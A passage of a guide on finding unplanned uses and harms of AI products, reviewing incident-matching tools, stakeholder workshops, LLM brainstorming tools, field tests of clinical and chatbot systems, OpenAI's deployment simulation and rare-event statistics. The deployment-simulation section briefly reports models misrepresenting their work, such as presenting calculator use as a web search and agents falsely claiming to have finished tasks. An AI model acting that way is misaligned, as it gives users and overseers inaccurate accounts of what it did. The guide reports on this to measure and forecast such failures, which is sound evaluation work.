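| Scale of operation | 0.940 | | |
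| Deployment setting | 0.859 | | Match |
| Output type | 0.762 | Match | |
| Target user group | 0.650 | | Match |
| Model class | 0.632 | | |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | | |
| Sum | | 1.940 | 2.567 |

The chatbot ranks higher, although the provider would learn much less from a wrong interview time than from the A-level case. Text similarity, which has a weight of 0.503, would probably widen the gap. The features describe what kind of product was involved but not why it did harm.

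The weights also partly reflect how Tang and colleagues trained the program. GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six qualities, and the program learned to reproduce the average rating. One of the six was whether the application domains matched, which favours incidents from the same industry, although incidents from other industries are often more informative for unplanned uses.

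A provider can partly work around this by describing the unplanned use as if it were the product. "Software that selects warehouse staff for redundancy" should bring up different incidents from "software that ranks job applicants".

In the main test, GPT-4o compared the program's recommendations with those of a simpler method that uses only text similarity. It chose the program's incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For 150 products from the later period, the figure was 85.3%. But GPT-4o had also supplied the training ratings, so the test largely measures whether the program learned to match GPT-4o's relevance ratings. A member of the research team rated 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance but not an independent check.

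RiskLens sometimes makes useful connections between industries. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it recommended a case in which users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, could see other people's private conversations. The text-only method suggested a dispute over the training data of an image generator.

Tang and colleagues also had 21 graduate students and researchers draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities surveyed, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group and no outside ratings of the plans. After spending up to two hours on a plan, people would probably prefer the revised version even if they had not used RiskLens.

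The participants' criticisms were more useful. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent hardly applies to a company that already obtains consent. Others asked about vulnerable groups, national law and existing safeguards. The researchers turned these comments into 13 more features and retrained the program. It now counts a shared failure mechanism, but gives it a weight of 0.356, compared with 0.823 for a shared application domain. The success rate against the text-only method rose to 91.4%, but this is not comparable with the earlier rate because the researchers had also rewritten GPT-4o's judging criteria to reflect the same comments.

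### Choosing and questioning affected people

People who work or live with a product's results know things that news articles do not report. A provider can start by recruiting those who lose most if the output is wrong. For a hiring tool, these are rejected applicants, who do not use the tool and whom its customers have no reason to suggest. The provider can then add people who see how the work is actually done, such as recruiters, shift managers and agency workers. A union or job centre is a better place to recruit them than a customer's HR department, which is likely to send people who are happy with the tool.

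At this stage, consulting a varied group of people matters more than consulting a large one, because the aim is to find uses, not to measure how common they are. A participant in a Google study realised that they had been thinking only about the United States, and had not considered that a government elsewhere might use the product to monitor their phone (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024, *Farsight*). A provider entering a new country should therefore hear from people who live there. It should pay participants for their time and interview workers separately from their managers, because few workers will describe a manager's misuse of software in front of that manager.

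Workshops are good at revealing people's routines. It is useful to ask participants what they did the last time software gave them a ranked list, who else saw the list, and where it went afterwards. They may mention a printout on a canteen wall or a spreadsheet that someone emailed to another site. Asking "What could go wrong with this tool?" is less useful because it tends to produce general worries about bias.

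In scenario writing, each participant writes a short story about a particular person, set some time after the product's release. Quieter people get an equal say, and the stories often follow the consequences further than a discussion would. But the stories take longer to analyse, and people may borrow their plots from films, so the organisers should ask for stories about an ordinary working day.

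A more structured approach is to give people a short scenario and ask what harm could follow. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) did this for hiring and medical diagnosis. Its scenarios covered five sources of bias: unrepresentative training data, poor proxies, the model's design, unrepresentative test data, and use in a context the system was not designed for. For hiring, each scenario put the reader in the position of an applicant, a marginalised group of applicants, a developer or the company.

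The participants were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in technical subjects, who first attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each read two scenarios and selected up to two harms per question from a fixed list. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. For job applicants, respondents most often selected lost opportunities, which 72% chose when the system had been tested on unrepresentative data. They agreed less when the system was used in an unplanned context. For marginalised groups in that case, demeaning treatment, stereotyping and erasure each received 33%.

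Tantalaki and colleagues also looked for harms that respondents selected unusually often for a particular bias. They used a lenient statistical threshold. About two of the 45 combinations of bias and harm for hiring developers would pass it by chance, and four passed. In one of the four, 12% selected "technology-facilitated violence" after reading about unrepresentative training data. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents chose this harm for scenarios that contained no violence.

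ECHO's results are therefore better for starting a discussion than for ranking risks. Most of the students have probably applied for jobs, but few have probably depended on warehouse work to pay their rent. The fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but respondents can't use it to report a harm the researchers left out. It also can't reveal a new use, because the scenario already specifies the use.

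### The complaint that consultation comes too late

Critics of consultation say that companies invite people in when the product is nearly finished and nothing important can change. By then, the provider has paid for the data, trained the model and promised a release date. Interviews in *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) provide evidence for this. One developer described thinking about risks as "more of an afterthought" than part of design, and developers of business products said they were usually given a use that someone else had already defined.

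The provider needs to consult affected people twice, once before it chooses what to predict and again when there is a prototype to try. The first consultation, which is the one usually recommended, can use scenarios, because people can respond to a story about a tool that doesn't exist yet. But they can't discover at that stage that the tool accepts 100 old applications at once, because nobody has decided that.

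Late consultation is also more useful for addressing unplanned uses than for challenging a product's basic purpose. A meeting two weeks before release won't help rejected applicants who object to anyone predicting how long they will stay in a job. But if workers warn then that managers will use the scores for redundancies, the provider can still block old applications or remove the export button.

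Neither reply helps if the provider can ignore what it hears. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a paper by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, says impact assessments need a forum that can compel developers to make changes. The ranking tool's file already includes a weak version of this, with written replies to comments and a named person who can stop the release. That person still works for the company, so a regulator or a works council with legal rights would be a stronger check.

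### Using language models to suggest uses and harms

Researchers had built several tools for this by 2024, using models that are now far out of date. Their methods and user studies remain useful.

AHA! takes a description of a product and has a language model list the people the product could affect, including those affected indirectly, such as an applicant's family. The program makes a grid with these people as rows and types of error as columns, such as wrongly rejecting a good applicant. For each cell, it writes a scenario in which the reader is that person and the system has made that error, ending with the unfinished sentence "you may be harmed because...". Paid online workers and GPT-3 then complete the sentence.

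Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 answers for five products from 98 workers and GPT-3. They judged only 7% of the answers meaningless, and the workers had written most of those. For hiring, the workers found an average of 11.1 types of harm per affected group, GPT-3 found 10.9, and together they found 13.6. So about 8.4 types were found by both (11.1 + 10.9 − 13.6), 2.7 by the workers alone, and 2.5 by GPT-3 alone. The paper presents this as a benefit of combining the two sources, but the combined set also contained twice as many answers, and doubling the answers from either source would probably have added some types too.

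The researchers also interviewed nine responsible AI professionals. All nine saw plausible harms in AHA!'s output that they thought they would have missed. Some worried that teams would copy the output instead of thinking, and that reviewing hundreds of suggestions would take too much work. The researchers recommend that teams list harms themselves first, then use AHA! as a check.

In early trials, when some scenarios didn't specify how the system's output would be used, both the workers and GPT-3 described problematic uses instead of harms. The researchers wanted descriptions of harms, so they specified the use. An assessor looking for new uses should leave the use unspecified.

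Farsight works inside the software that developers use to write prompts, the instructions given to a language model. It reads the prompt, shows news stories from the AI Incident Database, and generates a tree of possible uses, affected people and harms. The uses include intended, high-stakes and malicious ones. Developers can edit every branch of the tree. For a prompt that detects toxic text, Farsight sometimes suggested that HR departments might use it to screen job applicants for toxic behaviour, which most study participants hadn't expected.

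Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees who write prompts. Each participant first listed the harms of an email summariser without help, then practised on the toxicity detector with Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser without help. Those who had used Farsight found on average 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version found 3.00 more. The guide made almost no difference (−0.14). This is better evidence than the RiskLens study, because it has a comparison group and measures what people could do without the tool after practising.

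Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the extra harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. But the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the study can't establish whether the extra harms were worth finding. The more convincing result is that participants changed how they worked. At first most of them started from technical failures, as in an FMEA, but after using Farsight more of them started from who would use the product and for what.

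In ExploreGen, Herdel and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe uses of facial recognition by sector, purpose, capability, operator and the people affected. They supplied a list of 46 sectors because the model would otherwise have produced mostly well-known uses. They obtained 138 uses, eight of which GPT-4 marked as unlikely, including detecting plant diseases.

The list matched 72 of the 75 uses (96%) that the researchers had found in published papers, but the matching was loose. For example, "detect fatigue in individuals" counted as the same use as detecting tired drivers. The list missed three uses, including smart glasses that display strangers' names and social media activity. That omission is worrying because the people in view would have no say in whether their information was displayed.

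GPT-4 also classified each use under the EU's AI Act. Compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of the classifications, but they had seen the model's answer and reasoning before giving their own answers. They agreed only moderately with one another, and Herdel and colleagues suspect some may simply have accepted the model's classification. A provider should have a lawyer classify a few uses without seeing the model's answer.

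*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a newer tool that gives the language model an example of a risk that is too vague ("Creates bias in the system") and one that is specific enough, in which the system rates CVs with non-English names as lower quality. Asking for specific risks also works with human participants, because a team can test a specific suggestion.

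### Whether the predicted harms occur

These studies mostly measure how many ideas a method produces and whether people or a language model find them relevant. Those measures were reasonable when it was unclear whether a model could suggest anything sensible, but they matter less now that models can produce plausible suggestions almost without limit. A provider needs to know which of the suggested uses and harms will occur and which real problems the method will miss.

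None of the studies of AHA!, Farsight, ExploreGen, ECHO or RiskLens compares predicted harms with what later happened to the same products. The RiskLens study used later data only to check whether the program still picked relevant past incidents for new products. More generally, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) noted that researchers had done little to evaluate existing impact assessment forms in practice.

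A provider can compare these sources itself by saving a dated list of the uses and harms each one predicts before release. A year later, it collects complaints, support requests and interviews with customers, and calculates the share of reported uses and harms that were on each list. If customers reported 20 unplanned uses and the language model's list contained 12 of them, that list covered 60% of the known unplanned uses. The lists should be of similar length, since a list of 1,000 uses will contain most of them by chance.

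Two problems complicate checking a language model's predicted uses against what later happens. If a predicted use never appears, the prediction may have been wrong, or the provider may have prevented the use. A team that tests the method on old incidents also has to use a model trained before they happened. Otherwise, the model's training data may include reports of those incidents, which would make its predictions look much better than they are.

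### Three searches for the applicant-ranking tool

The invented provider now looks for uses beyond its own list. All the results here are invented too.

The team searches the incident records for software that scores people based on a form or application. It includes every industry because a search limited to hiring would bring up mostly uses it already knows. It then holds three workshops with 14 people in total: four rejected applicants in the first, five warehouse workers and a union representative in the second, and four recruiters and shift managers in the third. Finally, it gives a language model the purpose statement and a list of 30 sectors, and asks who in each might want such a score and what they would do with it. The model suggests 60 uses. The team merges duplicates, drops those that need information the tool doesn't have, and keeps five.

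| Use | Incident records | Workshops | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting everyone below a cut-off score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing staff for redundancy | | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring people who want to rent a flat | Yes | | Yes |
| Deciding which unemployed people get training | Yes | | |
| Giving low-scoring recruits only short contracts | | Yes | |
| Scoring an agency worker once and sending the score to every client | | Yes | |
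| Estimating whether a borrower's income is stable | | | Yes |
| Testing versions of a client's CV to get a higher score | | | Yes |

The last five uses each came from only one source. The model's list is the longest, but the uses that came only from the workshops are more urgent, because warehouse firms and temp agencies could start them immediately with the access they already have. A lender would first need a login and a reason to trust a warehouse tool.

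A worker who had been through something similar raised the problem of short contracts. A manager sees that the tool has rated a recruit "likely to leave" and offers a three-month contract instead of a permanent job. The recruit is gone after three months, so the prediction looks correct, and the next version of the tool is trained on that result. The design team had not thought of this because they had assumed that the score stopped mattering once a firm hired someone.

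The search also leads the provider to reclassify use by a landlord. It had classed that use as probably not reasonably foreseeable, since a landlord would need somebody else's login. The incident records confirm only that landlords like to score tenants. But when the team asks the warehouse workers about it, one mentions that their employer rents rooms to seasonal staff, and that the HR manager decides who gets a room. Because this employer is a landlord that already has a login, the provider moves the use to its list of reasonably foreseeable misuse and records the date and the reason.

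## Testing with real users, in new settings and on recorded use

A provider can use interviews, incident records and language models to identify what people might do with a product, but it has to let people use the product, preferably in a setting unlike the one where it was developed, to see what they actually do. Providers are often tempted to skip this step because the product has already done well in a test.

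### Why a good score may not carry over

A test score measures how well a product did on certain cases when certain people used it at a certain point in their work, and all of these can be different at another site.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it handles in use. The simplest form is unfamiliar input, such as a job application in a language the hypothetical ranking tool has never processed. The link between input and outcome can also change. Suppose a long commute predicts that warehouse workers in a big city will soon quit, because other warehouses are closer to home. In a town with one large employer, people with the same commute may stay for years, and the tool, if built on the city's data, would score them too low.

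A condition can also simply be rarer at the new site. Suppose a hospital alarm catches 60% of patients who have a dangerous infection and wrongly goes off for 15% of the others. If 4% of patients have the infection, one alarm in seven is correct:

(0.04 × 0.60) ÷ (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 0.14

At a hospital where 2% of patients have it, only one alarm in 13 is correct, and nurses may reasonably start to ignore it.

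New users and new workflows cause problems that no data set contains. A customer may leave out a fact the product needs, which developers trying their own product would know to include. In a new workflow, an accurate result may arrive too late to inform the decision.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

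*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 27,697 patients across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

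The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About one alert in eight concerned a patient who had sepsis. Doctors had often acted already, and only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well partly because its input reflected that suspicion. Before comparing sites, an assessor should check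 that the provider measured what the user cares about. The ranking tool, for example, predicts who will stay, but a user may want to know who will work well.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that tests of the first Epic model at other hospitals found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. One outside test is better than none, but it still measures performance in only one setting.

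In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84.

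The sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The model did worse at the two large referral hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and sepsis more often begins during the stay.

All four health systems had tuned the model beforehand, so the study can't show how the model performs without tuning. The researchers also counted sepsis only in patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection, which leaves out any case everyone missed. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

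### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. It was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. Thailand seemed an ideal place to use it, with about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist's assessment, while the software took less than ten minutes.

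For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying the system. The visits took place over eight months, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. It accepted only sharp, well-lit images, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected photograph had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid leave. The software also sent each image over the internet for analysis. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in two hours because the connection was slow.

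An accuracy figure would have shown almost none of this. Rejecting a blurred photograph is cautious and doesn't count as a wrong diagnosis, but it caused patients lost wages and worry. The project then had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

The system did well in later studies. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) studied 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for regional specialists who checked the same images, and raised about as many false alarms. In India, it has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked 4,537 images from 45 sites there and found that the system detected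 97.0% of severe cases.

But the system still classified 20.9% of the Indian images as unusable, compared with 13.1% for specialists. For patients over 60, the system's figure was 32.5%. The 97.0% covers only usable images on which three specialists could agree, so it probably overstates the system's accuracy. A provider that tests a product in a new setting should report how often it gives no answer, and for which people, as well as how often its answers are right.

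### Lay people with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people who, unlike nurses, had no training. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios in which the reader has symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache. Each person chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

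The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
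| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People also often failed to pick the right condition from those a model suggested. A model suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were correct. In one case, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

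These percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, with models that are now far out of date. Current models know more and may ask better questions, which would address part of the problem. It is also easier to dismiss a written scenario than a real headache.

The findings about test methods are more likely to last. The models' scores on medical exam questions barely predicted how well people would do when using the models. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient, a popular way to save money on human testers. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and they behaved too much alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Simulated users who all behave the same way are particularly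 unlikely to reveal unplanned uses. Newer models may imitate people better, but a provider that relies on them should first compare some of the results with those from real users.

### Choosing sites and people

A provider can begin by recording the people, language, equipment, workload and connected systems in its development setting, and who checks the results there. It can then look for test sites where these differ. It helps to include one site similar to the original, because if the product fails there too, the new setting isn't the cause.

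Failures are more likely at a site that differs in many respects, although their causes are easier to find at a site that differs in only one. A provider with a budget for three or four sites would find it hard to justify choosing only sites with small differences, so it should start with the most unusual places and investigate the causes of any failures afterwards.

Some important differences between sites, such as laboratory speed, are hard to guess, which is a reason to choose at least one site at random. Epic's second sepsis model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals vary in how fast they get one. At the four health systems, between 10 and 30% of patients with sepsis fell into this gap.

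Sites that volunteer tend to be well run and keen on the product, so the provider should also approach a customer with high staff turnover, old computers or a manager who dislikes the product.

Who should take part in a test depends on what the test is for. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the UK's adult population, which suits an estimate of average performance. But if 3% of a product's users have poor eyesight, a representative sample of 100 users includes only about three of them. A provider that wants to know how the product works for this group has to recruit more of them and report their results separately.

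### Briefing testers to use the product as they please

Testers who follow a script mostly confirm that the script works. To find out how people will use the product, the provider should give them a realistic goal and the material that customers get, then leave them alone. For the ranking tool, the briefing could be:

> You have 200 applications and need six people by Friday. This tool is on your computer, with its normal instructions. Use it however you would at work, or don't use it at all.

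The briefing shouldn't explain the product's limits beyond what the manual contains. If an organiser warns testers in person that a score doesn't measure how well someone works, the test can't show whether anybody reads that warning in the manual. Observers shouldn't correct testers' mistakes unless someone could get hurt. Trying out the briefing on a few people first also helps. Bean and colleagues ran three small pilots and rewrote their instructions as a result.

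In a second session, the organisers can ask testers what other work tasks the tool might help with, and let them try it on those tasks. The provider should record these uses separately, since they are weaker evidence of what people will do without encouragement.

People also behave better when somebody is watching. A manager is unlikely to misuse software with a researcher in the room, so the provider needs usage logs and interviews as well. Longer tests help too, because people stay close to the instructions on the first day and develop shortcuts once the work becomes routine. Few providers can spend eight months on visits, as Google's researchers did, but they will learn more from a month of use than from an afternoon.

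### Safeguards for field tests

A field test can harm people, and those at risk are often not the testers. It is safest to start with invented cases, as Bean and colleagues did. They recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after a product succeeds with those cases.

The next step can be a silent trial, in which the product processes real cases but nobody sees the results. This measures accuracy in the new setting at little risk. In the Thai clinics, it could have revealed the rejected photographs and the slow connections. A silent trial can't show what people choose to tell a product or how they respond to its results, which were the main problems in the chatbot study.

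When people act on the product's results during a test, somebody competent should check them. In the 2022 Thai study, specialists reviewed every image. This safeguard makes the test somewhat less realistic, since nurses may take less care if they know that a specialist will also look at the image. The provider has to accept this, because patients could go blind if errors went unchecked.

Testers and the people affected should give informed consent. A job applicant may not feel free to refuse, so the firm has to offer a way to apply without the tool and make sure that no one is put at a disadvantage for choosing it. An outside ethics committee can judge whether such arrangements are fair. A university committee reviewed the chatbot study, and a company without its own committee could ask a university committee to review its tests.

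The provider should also decide in advance what will stop the test, who can stop it, and how the firm will correct any wrong decision. The written plan should allow changes, like the one that spared Thai patients unnecessary trips.

### A field test of the applicant-ranking tool

The invented provider tests its tool at four firms for eight weeks. For the first two weeks, recruiters use it on copies of applications for jobs the firms have already filled. After that they use it on real vacancies, and a second recruiter, who can't see the scores, reads every application before the firm rejects anyone. The results are also invented.

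| Site | Difference from the development setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Large warehouse | Very little | Recruiters read about 60 of 200 applications, and the ranking worked as it had in the office |
| Temp agency | Results go to other firms | A consultant emailed the list of scores to three clients, without the instructions |
| Family firm | A shift manager hires, using paper forms | The manager photographed 90 handwritten forms. The tool read only part of 31 of them and gave those low scores |
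| Seasonal warehouse | 450 applications in ten days | Recruiters stopped after the first 25. The second reader found 14 suitable people further down |

The family firm's problem resembles the one in Thailand, but the ranking tool's design is worse because it gave bad scores to badly photographed forms, while Google's system rejected images it couldn't read. The provider adds a message saying when a form is unreadable. It then has to count how often the message appears, because applicants with untidy handwriting might otherwise wait longer for an answer or never get one.

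At the seasonal warehouse, the 14 people got interviews because of the second reader's check. The check also gave the provider its first evidence of how many suitable applicants the recruiters' shortcut would exclude.

### Deployment Simulation

Field tests are slow and involve few people. A provider that already has a product in use can also test a new version on records of how people used the old one. OpenAI described such a method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

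1. Sample past conversations. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. Regenerate the reply. The new model answers the message under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Audit for new failures. An automated search goes through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team isn't yet tracking.
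4. Freeze the forecasts. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions by which another model grades the replies, and counts each kind. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. Check them after release. The same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the rates.

Random sampling makes the forecasts possible. Developers usually choose test prompts because they are difficult, so the failure rate on them doesn't show how often users will see a failure. Real conversations also look less like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests or real use, it classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99 to 100% of conventional tests.

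### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real messages that had previously drawn bad replies. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

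Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. The prompts had produced no failures on that topic in any version, so they could not detect a change. Without extremism, the simulation still scores higher, with nine out of ten against seven out of ten for the prompts, though ten cases are too few to be sure by how much.

The typical forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was fairly close. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

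A smaller forecasting error matters more for unplanned uses. Emotional reliance, which OpenAI had failed to test for before its April 2025 update, rose from 12.6 to 32.1 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, while the simulation had forecast 10.6. The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't capture how a person changes over weeks with a new model. That may explain part of the error, but the researchers did not test this, and they report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

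The simulation's average score was also no better than that of the simplest forecast, which is that each rate will stay the same as for the last release. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but many rates had barely changed, and for those it mostly added its own errors. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight of 11 cases. Providers most need to know about large changes, but they learn which rates changed only after release, so they can't know beforehand which forecasts to trust.

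The published results for GPT-5.4 use forecasts that OpenAI registered on 20 April 2026, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. OpenAI had registered earlier forecasts on 6 March, before the release, but then improved its method and registered new ones.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that if the simulation had imitated the live product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences more easily than they can predict how users will change. But all the releases were versions of the same chatbot, a few months apart. What people ask of a product could change much more when it gains a major new function.

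Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past responses, a model trying to pick out the real record was right only about half the time.

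### Public chat data for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually can't see a company's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent records. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to notice that a problem is common, but not to certify that its rate is below a strict limit.

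For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat contains mostly short chats, with no more than two user messages in about two-thirds of those sampled. People are also less likely to confide in a chatbot when they know that strangers will read their conversations. WildChat is therefore probably a poor source of examples of the kind of personal use that OpenAI overlooked in 2025.

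### What recorded use leaves out

Recorded conversations can reveal a use the provider has missed, if someone looks for it, but not a use that people have yet to invent. In its audit, OpenAI searches for new misbehaviour by the model, not new purposes among users, but a provider could sort the same sample by purpose. A purpose that accounts for one in 1,000 conversations would appear about 100 times in a random sample of 100,000. Behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages needs other methods of estimation.

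The sample can also exclude existing uses. OpenAI left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, other companies' software built on its models, and users who had not allowed it to use their data for improving models. The sample would miss a recruiter who attaches 50 CVs in a company account and asks for a ranking, for at least two of these reasons. Some exclusions protect privacy and should stay, but the provider should list them in the risk management file and cover the missing uses with field tests.

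A first product starts with no records of its own use. The provider of the ranking tool could use records from a similar product or public data, if any exist, but both reflect what people did with something else. The first records of people using the tool itself come from its eight weeks of field tests at four firms.

When the provider develops a second version, it can run a year of past applications through it, subject to the applicants' privacy rights. Before any firm sees the new scores, the provider can check whether people with gaps in their CVs would drop down the list. But the tool's own safeguards limit these records. It rejects forms more than 90 days old, so an attempt to score current staff leaves only a line in the error log. The provider should keep those lines, because a sudden run of 100 rejected forms from one manager may be the only sign that redundancies are planned.

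## Estimating rare harms and harms not yet found

No matter how thoroughly a provider searches and tests, its list of harms will be incomplete, because some harms are rare and others are ones nobody thought of. The provider can't describe these missing harms, but it can sometimes estimate how common they might be. Statisticians developed methods for this while working on surgery, code-breaking and floods. Each method assumes something about unseen cases, which is a bigger problem for unplanned uses than planned ones.

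### The rule of three

A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a serious complication can't conclude that the risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

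(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose the provider of the invented ranking tool checks 3,000 applications by hand and finds none where the tool gave one applicant's score to another. The upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, so a million applications could still produce up to 1,000 mix-ups. The true number may well be zero, but checking 3,000 applications isn't enough to show that.

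The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of harm, that the trials are independent, that the checker notices every mix-up, and that future applications resemble the tested ones. If the checker notices only half the mix-ups, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Whether the applications are independent matters more. All 3,000 came from four firms, and if mix-ups depend on how a firm stores its files, the provider has in effect tested only four cases. The exact 95% upper confidence bound for four clean trials is 53% (1 − 0.05^¼), so mix-ups could occur at half of all firms.

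The rule also leaves out anything people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses contrast agents, which make organs easier to see on scans. The established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that the two agents are probably about equally risky, with a 95% chance that the new one is less than five times as risky. Combining this belief with the results from the 167 patients gives an upper bound of 0.11%.

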